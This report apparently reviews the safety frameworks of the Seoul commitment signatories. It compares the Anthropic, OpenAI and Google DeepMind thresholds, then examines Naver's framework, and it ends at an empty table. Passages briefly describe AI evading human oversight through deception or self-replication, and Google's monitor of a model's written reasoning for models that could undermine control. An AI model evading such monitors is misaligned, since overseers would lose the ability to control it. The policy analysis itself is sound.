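# Frontier safety frameworks of the smaller companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments

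## What the Seoul commitments asked for and who signed them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by AI companies about how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. These are risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. Sixteen companies made the commitments to the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, and four more had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how it will measure these risks and what it will do about them. The commitments carry no penalty for companies that break them.

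Companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the nonprofit that first proposed them. By the time of the summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had one, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, traces the Seoul commitments to those three frameworks. The other signatories were agreeing to write a kind of document that the leading developers had designed for their own use.

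### The vocabulary of a safety framework

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger protections. For instance, a company might decide that once a model can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon, the model will stay in-house until specified safeguards are ready. The threshold is a proxy for risk, which is harder to measure. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes using thresholds this way as current best practice.

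A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. METR reports that Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk by running trials of how much the model helped novices and by scoring it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Testers who make little effort will underestimate what a model can do, so several frameworks also include a promise to draw out its full abilities.

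A mitigation is a measure that lowers risk. Some mitigations, such as filters that block requests about weapons, control how people use a model. Others protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, from theft.

Several of the weaker signatories release open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot recall the downloaded copies, and users can remove the built-in safeguards, so the developer has to do any checks before release.

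### The eight commitments

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), an archive copy of the full text from September 2024, opens with a general pledge and a list of good practices. These include red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images. Eight numbered commitments follow, grouped under three "outcomes": managing risk (I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII).

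Under Commitment I, companies assess a model's risks throughout its life, always before deployment and "as appropriate" before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the mitigations work. They should also consider results from independent evaluators and home governments, as appropriate.

Commitment II, on thresholds, is the most detailed. Each company sets the points at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, then checks whether a model has crossed them and how close it has come. It should take advice from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate, and respect the international agreements that government has joined. It should also explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.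 Under a footnote, a company may define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. A company that wrote only that it would not tolerate "unacceptable danger" would not meet this requirement.

Under Commitment III, companies explain how they will choose and apply measures to keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or securing its unreleased weights. The security example covers only unreleased weights, so it leaves the developer of an open-weight model with little to secure after release.

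Under Commitment IV, the halting condition, companies set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a risk threshold. They continue developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation is enough, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, used a name that stuck in the press but is slightly misleading, because the promise concerns a company's decisions and involves no device for switching off a running model. The promise covers development as well as release. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether its mitigations have worked.

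Commitment V is a promise to keep investing in all this and to contribute to emerging standards.

Commitment VI, a single sentence, is the only one on accountability. It commits companies to adhere to the first five commitments, develop and keep reviewing their internal governance, and assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". It does not require a named officer, a board vote or an outside auditor, so a committee of the executives who also decide on product launches would satisfy it.

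### What a company had to publish and what it could keep back

Under the opening pledge, each signatory has to show how it has met the commitments by publishing a safety framework that deals with severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives as the due date. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, gives a slightly earlier deadline, with companies releasing their thresholds "ahead of" the summit.

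The commitments imply that a framework should give its thresholds, with reasons and examples, and explain how the company chooses mitigations and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Under Commitment VIII, it should also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company can comply by stating that no outsider takes part.

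Under Commitment VII, companies agree to be transparent with the public about how they carry out Commitments I to VI, with two exceptions: information that would increase risk, and sensitive commercial information whose disclosure would do harm out of proportion to the benefit for society. A detailed account of how testers got weapons advice out of a model could fall under the first exception, and the design of an unreleased model under the second. Companies should still share withheld information with trusted actors, such as their home governments, as appropriate. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* singled out this clause as a limit on the commitments as a whole. The limit is wide, since only the company weighs the harm against the benefit. But both exceptions apply to details of implementation, so neither excuses a company from publishing a framework.

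The definitions provide a better excuse. The governments defined frontier AI as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a footnote restricts every mention of "models" in the commitments to models of that kind. A company several steps behind could argue that it had no frontier model to assess and therefore nothing to demonstrate. The text does not rule out this reading, but it is hard to reconcile with the press release, in which the UK government listed all sixteen companies by name and wrote that they "will each publish" frameworks unless they had already done so.

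Companies writing a framework for the first time had some help. The Frontier Model Forum matched the parts of a framework to the numbered commitments, though its only members in May 2024, according to Sloan, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) gathered current thinking on risk assessment, mitigation and governance, but it appeared on 5 February 2025, five days before the summit opened. METR, which indexes the published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" companies, which was the closest thing to a template for a developer behind the frontier.

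### Why each company sets its own thresholds, and why nobody enforces them

Governments had not yet set thresholds of their own. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement saying they planned to identify thresholds with companies, academics and civil society (reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They hoped to have proposals before the French summit, which was also the companies' deadline, so a company that wanted to start from an official threshold would have had to wait until its own framework was nearly due. The ministers agreed on two examples of abilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deception or by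 self-replication without permission. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement (Jackson, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), so the home government of the one Chinese company among the original signatories was not part of the plan.

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would work out together where risks become severe. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already defended a flexible approach on the ground that practice was still evolving. Donelan told Landi (2024), in *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says*, that the government first needed to understand the risks and that a law must not be out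 of date by the time it is published. For the same reason, the commitments let a company revise its approach as the science develops, provided it says so publicly and gives its reasons.

This is a reasonable argument for leaving numbers out of a pledge in May 2024, but a weaker one for having no consequences at all. Critics immediately objected to the lack of consequences. Joseph Thacker of the security company AppOmni told reporters that he had seen no mention of any, and Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to companies determining for themselves what is safe; Jackson quotes both. Even supporters treated the pledge as a first step. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed it in the government's press release but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously have to" accompany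 it. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". There was already some reason for doubt. Four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, to let the British government test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so.

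Publicity was the remaining way to hold companies to the commitments. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. This can put pressure on a company that publishes a poor framework, because readers can compare it with better ones, but they have much less to judge when a company publishes nothing.

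Governments have continued to use voluntary pledges since Seoul. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an American pledge in September 2026 centred on independent audits and internal controls. In November 2026 the French company Mistral AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the call lacked enforcement power.

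### The signatories

Nine of the original sixteen signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere (Canada), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), and Zhipu AI (China). The British government emphasized this geographic spread, and it was unusual for a Chinese company to be included.

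The four later signatories are Magic and NVIDIA, from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI, from China. The UK government made their names public on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began, when it updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new names that day, but the ministry did not answer its questions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that DeepSeek and sixteen other companies had signed a separate set of AI safety commitments in China in December 2024, with much the same language on red-teaming and transparency.

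A signatory counts as smaller here if its models were well behind the frontier at the time of the Paris summit. Samsung and IBM therefore count, although both are enormous businesses, while Meta and xAI do not, because their models were close to the best. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA are a judgement call. Their own models trailed too, but Microsoft and Amazon are major backers of OpenAI and Anthropic, and NVIDIA makes the chips most frontier developers depend on. This report leaves them out because their position has little in common with that of a start-up or a national champion trying to catch up. That leaves twelve companies. The last column shows what METR had found from each.

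| Smaller signatory | Home | Main business in AI | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | South Korea | Models for its search engine and other services | AI Safety Framework |
| Magic | United States | Automated programming | AGI Readiness Policy |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Technology group, models and data centres | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Cohere | Canada | Language models for businesses | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
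| Mistral AI | France | Language models, many of them open-weight | None |
| Zhipu AI | China | Large language models | None |
| MiniMax | China | Multimodal models and character chatbots | None |
| 01.AI | China | Open-source language models | None |
| Inflection AI | United States | Chatbots | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Research institute, open-source language models | None |
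| IBM | United States | Models for businesses | Only a summary of existing governance practices |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | AI on phones and other devices | Only a framework for on-device AI |

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories. All eight companies outside the table had published one, as had four of the twelve in it. Inflection AI had not, although its co-founder Reid Hoffman said in the May 2024 press release that the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit.

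## The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the standard of comparison

When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, the three leading developers had frameworks of different ages. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was nearly fourteen months old and predated the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was an October 2024 rewrite of a September 2023 policy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which covers Google DeepMind's models, was six days old and had replaced a first version from May 2024.

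All three frameworks rely on capability thresholds, but they differ in how they define dangerous capabilities and in how firmly each company committed to the protections.

### A biological-weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy

In February 2025, Anthropic had two capability thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic named this threshold CBRN-3 a few weeks after the summit, in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

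Anthropic judges whether a model "significantly" helps attackers by comparing what they could achieve with full access to it to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise. Fixing the year stops the threshold from rising as everyone's models improve. Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice. It also keeps a more exact list of worrying abilities, which it treats as sensitive, so outsiders cannot see precisely where the threshold is.

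Anthropic tests new models in two stages. It first checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested in full. A model counts as notably more capable if its improvement on relevant tests matches what the older model would have gained from four times as much training compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. If neither is true, no further testing is required, although the staff member in charge of the policy can still order it.

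The full assessment should ideally finish within about a month. Testers identify the routes an attacker might take and the points where attackers currently get stuck, then test whether the model has the skills needed to get past those points. They use versions of the model without safety training, because a real attacker might steal the weights or find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards). They also give the model the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have, and they informally forecast how much the results will improve before the next round.

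The burden of proof in Anthropic's framework matters more than any single test. Anthropic has to make a convincing case that a model is well short of the threshold. If it cannot, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold, even if it has not found the model to be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reported that it switched on the stricter safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, and that in unclear cases it had applied them as a precaution. Its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

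A model that crosses CBRN-3 needs two sets of protections, which Anthropic calls the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards. To meet the deployment standard, which covers misuse, Anthropic has to build several layers of defence, fix jailbreaks quickly, monitor use, and show through red-teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. In a footnote, Anthropic warned that this red-teaming may be difficult or impossible to pass once a developer releases the weights, because users can probably remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Under a rule like this, a developer could hardly ever release the weights of a model above CBRN-3.

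Anthropic's security standard covers theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not by state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees for security and related work, which would be two to four people in a start-up of forty.

If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic can use interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those are not enough, it has to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold, or delete the weights if the gap is in security. It also has to pause training any model with equal or greater capabilities until it meets the security standard, but unfinished deployment safeguards do not require a pause. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

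A footnote in the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate.

### OpenAI's scale from low to critical

OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. In the CBRN category, a low-rated model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and a medium-rated one gives meaningful help to experts. A high-rated model could help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a threat, which makes the rating close to Anthropic's CBRN-3. A model is also rated high if it could help an expert to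 develop a new kind of threat. A critical-rated model could help anyone, even without training, to create a known threat, help an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole engineering process without a human.

OpenAI rated each model twice in each category, before and after mitigations. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after mitigations was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. For the reasoning model o3-mini, OpenAI published a scorecard with a low for cybersecurity and a medium in the other three categories, so it could release the model.

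Anthropic specified the protections a dangerous model must have, while OpenAI specified how much risk could remain and left the choice of protections open. OpenAI's framework had the advantage of covering persuasion and cyberattacks, for which Anthropic had no thresholds. It also called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, compared with Anthropic's fourfold increase. But the reliability of its ratings after mitigations depended on how well OpenAI judged its own safeguards. OpenAI called its risk levels speculative, and its sample scorecard had placeholders instead of results, such as "X%" for the most that access to GPT would improve biologists' performance over using a search engine alone.

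### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it can significantly assist an attacker with few resources and so substantially increase that attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The baseline is an attacker who has no generative AI.

Google's main addition is an explicit safety margin. It sets the alert threshold for its "early warning evaluations" so that a model triggers an alert before it can reach the critical level between two rounds of testing. An alert leads to a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, Google prepares a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptably low, and an internal body has to find it adequate before general release.

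Google borrowed a five-level scale for the security of model weights from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommended only level 2 for the CBRN threshold, reasoning that attackers with few resources are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. It recommended level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, because a well-resourced thief could use it to build much more powerful models.

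Google also set two separate thresholds for deception by the model. A model reaches the lower one when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that Google cannot rule out that it could undermine human control. Google's response is to use an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. That monitor is no longer adequate above the higher threshold, for which Google proposed only further research.

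| Weapons threshold in February 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical training | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or an expert seeking a new threat | An attacker with few resources |
| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | Existing resources such as textbooks and search engines | No generative AI |
| Protection | ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Mitigations that bring the rating down to medium, and stronger security | Safety case before general release; security level 2 recommended |
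| If protection is missing | Interim measures, then withdrawal or deletion of weights; pause in training if security falls short | No release; no further development if the rating stays critical | A hold on release or development "may" follow |
| Exception for rivals' conduct | Yes | No | Yes |

### Weaknesses of the three frameworks in February 2025

The weapons thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningfully" and "substantial", so two competent testers could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, and these thresholds only partly meet that standard.

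In 2023 Anthropic wrote more exact rules, including tests chosen in advance and a sixfold safety buffer, but it dropped them in October 2024. It defended the change by arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The argument seems right about the tests, but the change means outsiders can no longer compare a score with a published limit and have to trust the company's overall judgement.

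The thresholds for automated AI research were more exact. Google gave the example of AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 pace, and Anthropic set its threshold at two years of average progress within one year. Both companies would still measure progress largely with their own internal data.

Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for the level above ASL-3, and it promised only to keep studying the risk of cyberattacks.

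Google's weakness was more basic, because much of its framework was advice to the industry. Google recommended some mitigations for all developers collectively and wrote that its own adoption "may depend on" whether others adopted similar protocols. If the available mitigations were not enough, its response plan "may involve" a hold on deployment or development, whereas in Seoul Google had promised not to develop or deploy such a model at all. A company could comply with a framework like this while doing very little, although that does not mean Google did little in practice.

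At all three companies, the chief executive or an internal council made the final decision, though OpenAI's board could reverse it.

These faults in the three companies' frameworks limit which criticisms of a smaller signatory are fair. In February 2025 it was normal for a framework to have a threshold without a number or to leave the final decision to executives, but unusual for one to have no capability threshold at all or to omit what the company would do when a model reached one.

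### How the companies have changed their frameworks since

All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so a comparison between them and a smaller signatory has to name its date.

OpenAI revised its framework first, on 15 April 2025. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept the high and critical levels and removed low and medium, which OpenAI said had played no operational role. It reduced the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological threats became a subject for further research. OpenAI also removed persuasion, a change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in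 damage. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules.

Version 2 also changed the test for release. Under the beta, a model needed a rating of medium or lower after mitigations. Now a model at the high level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal group. OpenAI must argue for each safeguard in more detail than before, but readers have no rating to check.

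Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but a critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it had not yet specified any. The problem became more immediate on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model.

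Version 2 also added an exception that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has released a high or critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must also judge that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Google's, which require only that rivals have not adopted similar protocols.

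Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3 of its framework on 22 September 2025. The new version defines its critical levels more precisely and describes the company's risk assessments in more detail, including an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added another type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credited the updated framework with newly covering manipulation, misalignment and models in internal use. Google added manipulation after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, so the leading companies do not agree on which risks belong in a framework. This makes it harder to fault a smaller company for leaving one out.

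The largest change came from Anthropic. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that approach with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

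Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework lists the CBRN-3 threshold as "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". For this threshold, Anthropic still promises, on its own account, protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, it promises to extend those protections to more uses. The stronger measures, probably including security at around RAND's level 4, have moved to its recommendations for the industry.

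Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If careful developers pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also argues that no single company can achieve some of the highest safeguards. RAND, for example, considers its top level of security currently impossible without help from governments.

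Every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by committing to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. Its behaviour therefore depends on what others can credibly promise, which is one reason the frameworks of companies that are catching up matter.

In exchange, Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it will publicly grade itself. The roadmap goals are not hard commitments. The new policy probably gives outsiders more information than the old one did, but it gives them less to hold the company to.

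In July 2026 a panel of seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. The reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

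The companies' texts support most of the finding for Anthropic, which openly gave up the unilateral commitment, and for OpenAI, which added an exception. Russell's version is too strong for Anthropic, which still promises some protections regardless of what its rivals do. Google's framework supports the finding less clearly, because the February 2025 version already said only that a hold might follow. The promise all four companies made in Seoul was firmer and had no exception for what competitors do.

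## Naver: quarterly reviews in 2024, a service-safety policy in 2026

Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine, announced its safety framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul summit and nearly eight months before the Paris deadline. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* called it the first attempt of its kind in the country. That August, Naver's blog post *NAVER's approach to AI safety* (2024) described the company's language model, HyperCLOVA X, as a frontier AI model. This made it hard for Naver to argue, as some signatories might, that the commitments did not apply to it.

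### Loss of control and misuse

Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. It defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", which the Korean text explains as a future in which people can no longer influence AI systems. This definition excludes present-day automation. Misuse means using AI to develop biochemical weapons, or otherwise using a system against its original purpose.

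In the Korean version, Naver adds that the risk of losing control of a model does not grow steadily as performance improves, although some people think it could arise once systems become sophisticated enough. Naver also writes that the risk of misuse exists regardless of how advanced a system is. Capability thresholds are based on the assumption that more capable models are more dangerous, so these remarks may explain why Naver set none. Naver's view of misuse holds for fraud or abuse, where a weak model is often good enough, but not for biological weapons, because a model that knows no more than a textbook gives an attacker little help.

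### A review every three months

Naver's "risk assessment scale" for loss of control sorts AI into three classes by technological level. Frontier AI has the highest capabilities available now or in the next few years. Naver aims to review frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Hyperscale AI, which seems to mean very large models below the frontier, has no review cycle. Naver will decide how often to review the third class, future AI, once its capabilities are clearer.

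Naver does not explain how it distinguishes hyperscale AI from frontier AI. In one sentence of its August blog post, it described HyperCLOVA X as both a frontier model and the world's third "hyper-scale generative AI model". The label matters because Naver has to review a model every quarter if it is frontier AI, but not at all if it is hyperscale.

The sixfold rule is hard to apply to test scores, because a model that already answers 20% of the questions correctly cannot score six times higher. Naver therefore suggests using the amount of computing used in training as an indicator, since performance usually rises with size. The Korean text allows an approximate figure. The extra review only matters if a model improves sixfold within three months of its last review, so it is less important than it looks.

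Google DeepMind had published the same two numbers exactly a month earlier, in the framework announced on 17 May in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). In that first version, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, training data, computing power and better algorithms in a single measure. Naver does not cite Google, but the match is probably not a coincidence.

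Google used the two numbers to set the safety margin in its early warning tests. It wanted a model to trigger an alert while still at least a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a critical level.

Naver adopted the review intervals without the capability levels. Its framework specifies when staff should hold a review, but not what they should look for, what result would be alarming, or how to respond to signs of losing control. These omissions are more serious than the vague definition of "sixfold", because even a perfectly measured trigger would only lead to another review of the same kind.

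### The misuse matrix

For misuse, Naver asks its staff to classify each system by its purpose and its need for safety guardrails. These two classifications place the system in one of four cells.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Low risk: release the system and monitor it afterwards | Risk identified: withhold the system until additional safety measures are in place |
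| Special purpose | Risk identified: open the system only to authorised users | High risk: do not release the system |

The Korean text's example of a special purpose is the development of biochemical substances, and Naver's announcement has a similar phrase, so the term refers to a legitimate but sensitive field of work. The English text gives "biochemical weaponization" instead, which makes little sense because no company would offer authorised users a system for making weapons.

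Suppose Naver has trained a public chatbot that knows a lot of chemistry. Because the chatbot's purpose is general, Naver has to prevent people from using its special-use abilities, for instance by training it to refuse questions about making toxic agents. Teams from different departments then estimate how likely the chatbot is to cause harm over its lifetime. If it refuses reliably, they might rate the need for guardrails as low, and Naver can release the chatbot and monitor it. If a simple jailbreak gets it to answer, they should rate the need as high. Naver then withholds the chatbot until it has improved the safeguards and judges that the risk is "sufficiently mitigated".

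Suppose Naver adapts the same model for drug researchers and removes the refusals because these users need the answers. The model now has a special purpose, so Naver can give access only to qualified researchers if the need for safety measures is low, and cannot release the model at all if the need is high. Naver wrote that such a case could arise "in theory". Its announcement was less strict than its matrix. It allowed any system with a high need for safety measures, whatever its purpose, to be released once those measures had reduced the risk, and that would include the drug-research model.

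The four outcomes are clear enough for a product team to follow, but choosing between low and high is harder. Naver gives no test score, set of questions or amount of help to an attacker that would move the chatbot from one column to the other. Two teams could disagree about the same jailbreak, and nobody outside Naver could tell which had applied the framework correctly.

### What the 2024 framework left out

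METR's December 2025 survey of twelve published frameworks looked for nine common elements and found five in Naver's. Naver's framework included deployment mitigations, a condition for halting deployment, a timetable for evaluations, accountability arrangements and a promise to update the framework. It had no capability thresholds, no security measures for model weights, no condition for halting development and no plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

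Naver was the only one of the twelve companies whose framework did not cover the security of model weights. This undermines the rest of the framework, because monitoring and restricted access protect a model only while Naver is running it. Someone who stole the weights of the drug-research model could use it without either safeguard.

In Seoul, Naver promised that in the extreme case it would not develop a dangerous model, but its matrix covers only release. This gap matters most for loss of control, because a system that people could no longer influence might do harm inside the company before anyone decided whether to launch it.

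Naver tested its models, but mostly for less severe risks. At a public red-teaming event in April 2024, participants attacked language models in seven areas: human rights violations, disinformation, inconsistency, cyberattacks, bias, illegal content and jailbreaks. Naver's own red team regularly covered fourteen areas, including hate speech, factual errors and copyright infringement. The framework also lists three Korean datasets on sensitive questions and social bias (SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ). Only the work on cyberattacks comes close to a severe risk, and Naver named no test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could escape human control.

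This is partly because Naver wanted a framework for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country builds with its own infrastructure and data. Its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, argued in the announcement that culture, geopolitics and local understanding affect the safety of AI as well as its performance. Naver planned to develop such systems with other countries and to create benchmarks for the risks particular to each culture. The argument has some merit, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Korean, and foreign testers may not recognise a Korean slur. But the danger from weapons such as nerve agents doesn't depend on culture, so a company that builds local benchmarks still needs to test for weapons risks.

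Naver's framework was a reasonable first attempt for June 2024. Google called its first version exploratory and did not expect to have it fully working until early 2025. Naver also promised to make its framework more concrete. But Google published a second version before the Paris summit, and Naver took two years to publish one.

### Version 2.0 and the move from models to services

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) is dated 7 July 2026, and Naver presented it the next day at a forum in Seoul. In it, Naver calls the 2024 framework "NAVER ASF Beta", although the 2024 document does not use that name. The new version covers services, such as a search assistant or a shopping agent, whereas the 2024 one concentrated on models.

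Naver gives three reasons for the change. First, it is building AI into its existing products, and the same model can carry different risks in different services. Second, it increasingly combines several models, its own and other companies', within one service, whereas in 2024 a single large model usually handled every request. Third, South Korea's AI Basic Act came into effect on 22 January 2026. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* (Lee, 2026) quotes Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's policy on AI safety, as saying that the problem is now how to safely design and run services for tens of millions of people.

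There is a good argument for checking services as well as models. A model does less damage when it gets the weather wrong than when it makes a mistake with a customer's money, and testing the model alone would miss that difference. Two models that are harmless separately could also be harmful in combination. But Naver still needs to check the models themselves. It trains some of its own, and version 2.0 gives duties to the teams that develop them. Checks on services also wouldn't cover a stolen model, which could be run outside any Naver service.

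Version 2.0 sorts risks into nine categories by combining three groups that could be harmed with three kinds of harm. The groups are users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". The kinds of harm are danger to life and physical safety, damage to economic interests and unjust discrimination. Staff use the categories to decide which risks to examine in a particular service.

They then place the service in a new matrix. A service belongs to the special domain if it falls in an area of "High-Impact AI" under the AI Basic Act, and to the general domain otherwise. Naver rates the risk of a special-domain service as high or notable, depending on its likely impact. In the general domain, it rates the risk as notable if the service has a broad scope, and as low if the service has a narrow scope and little impact.

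| | 2024 framework | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
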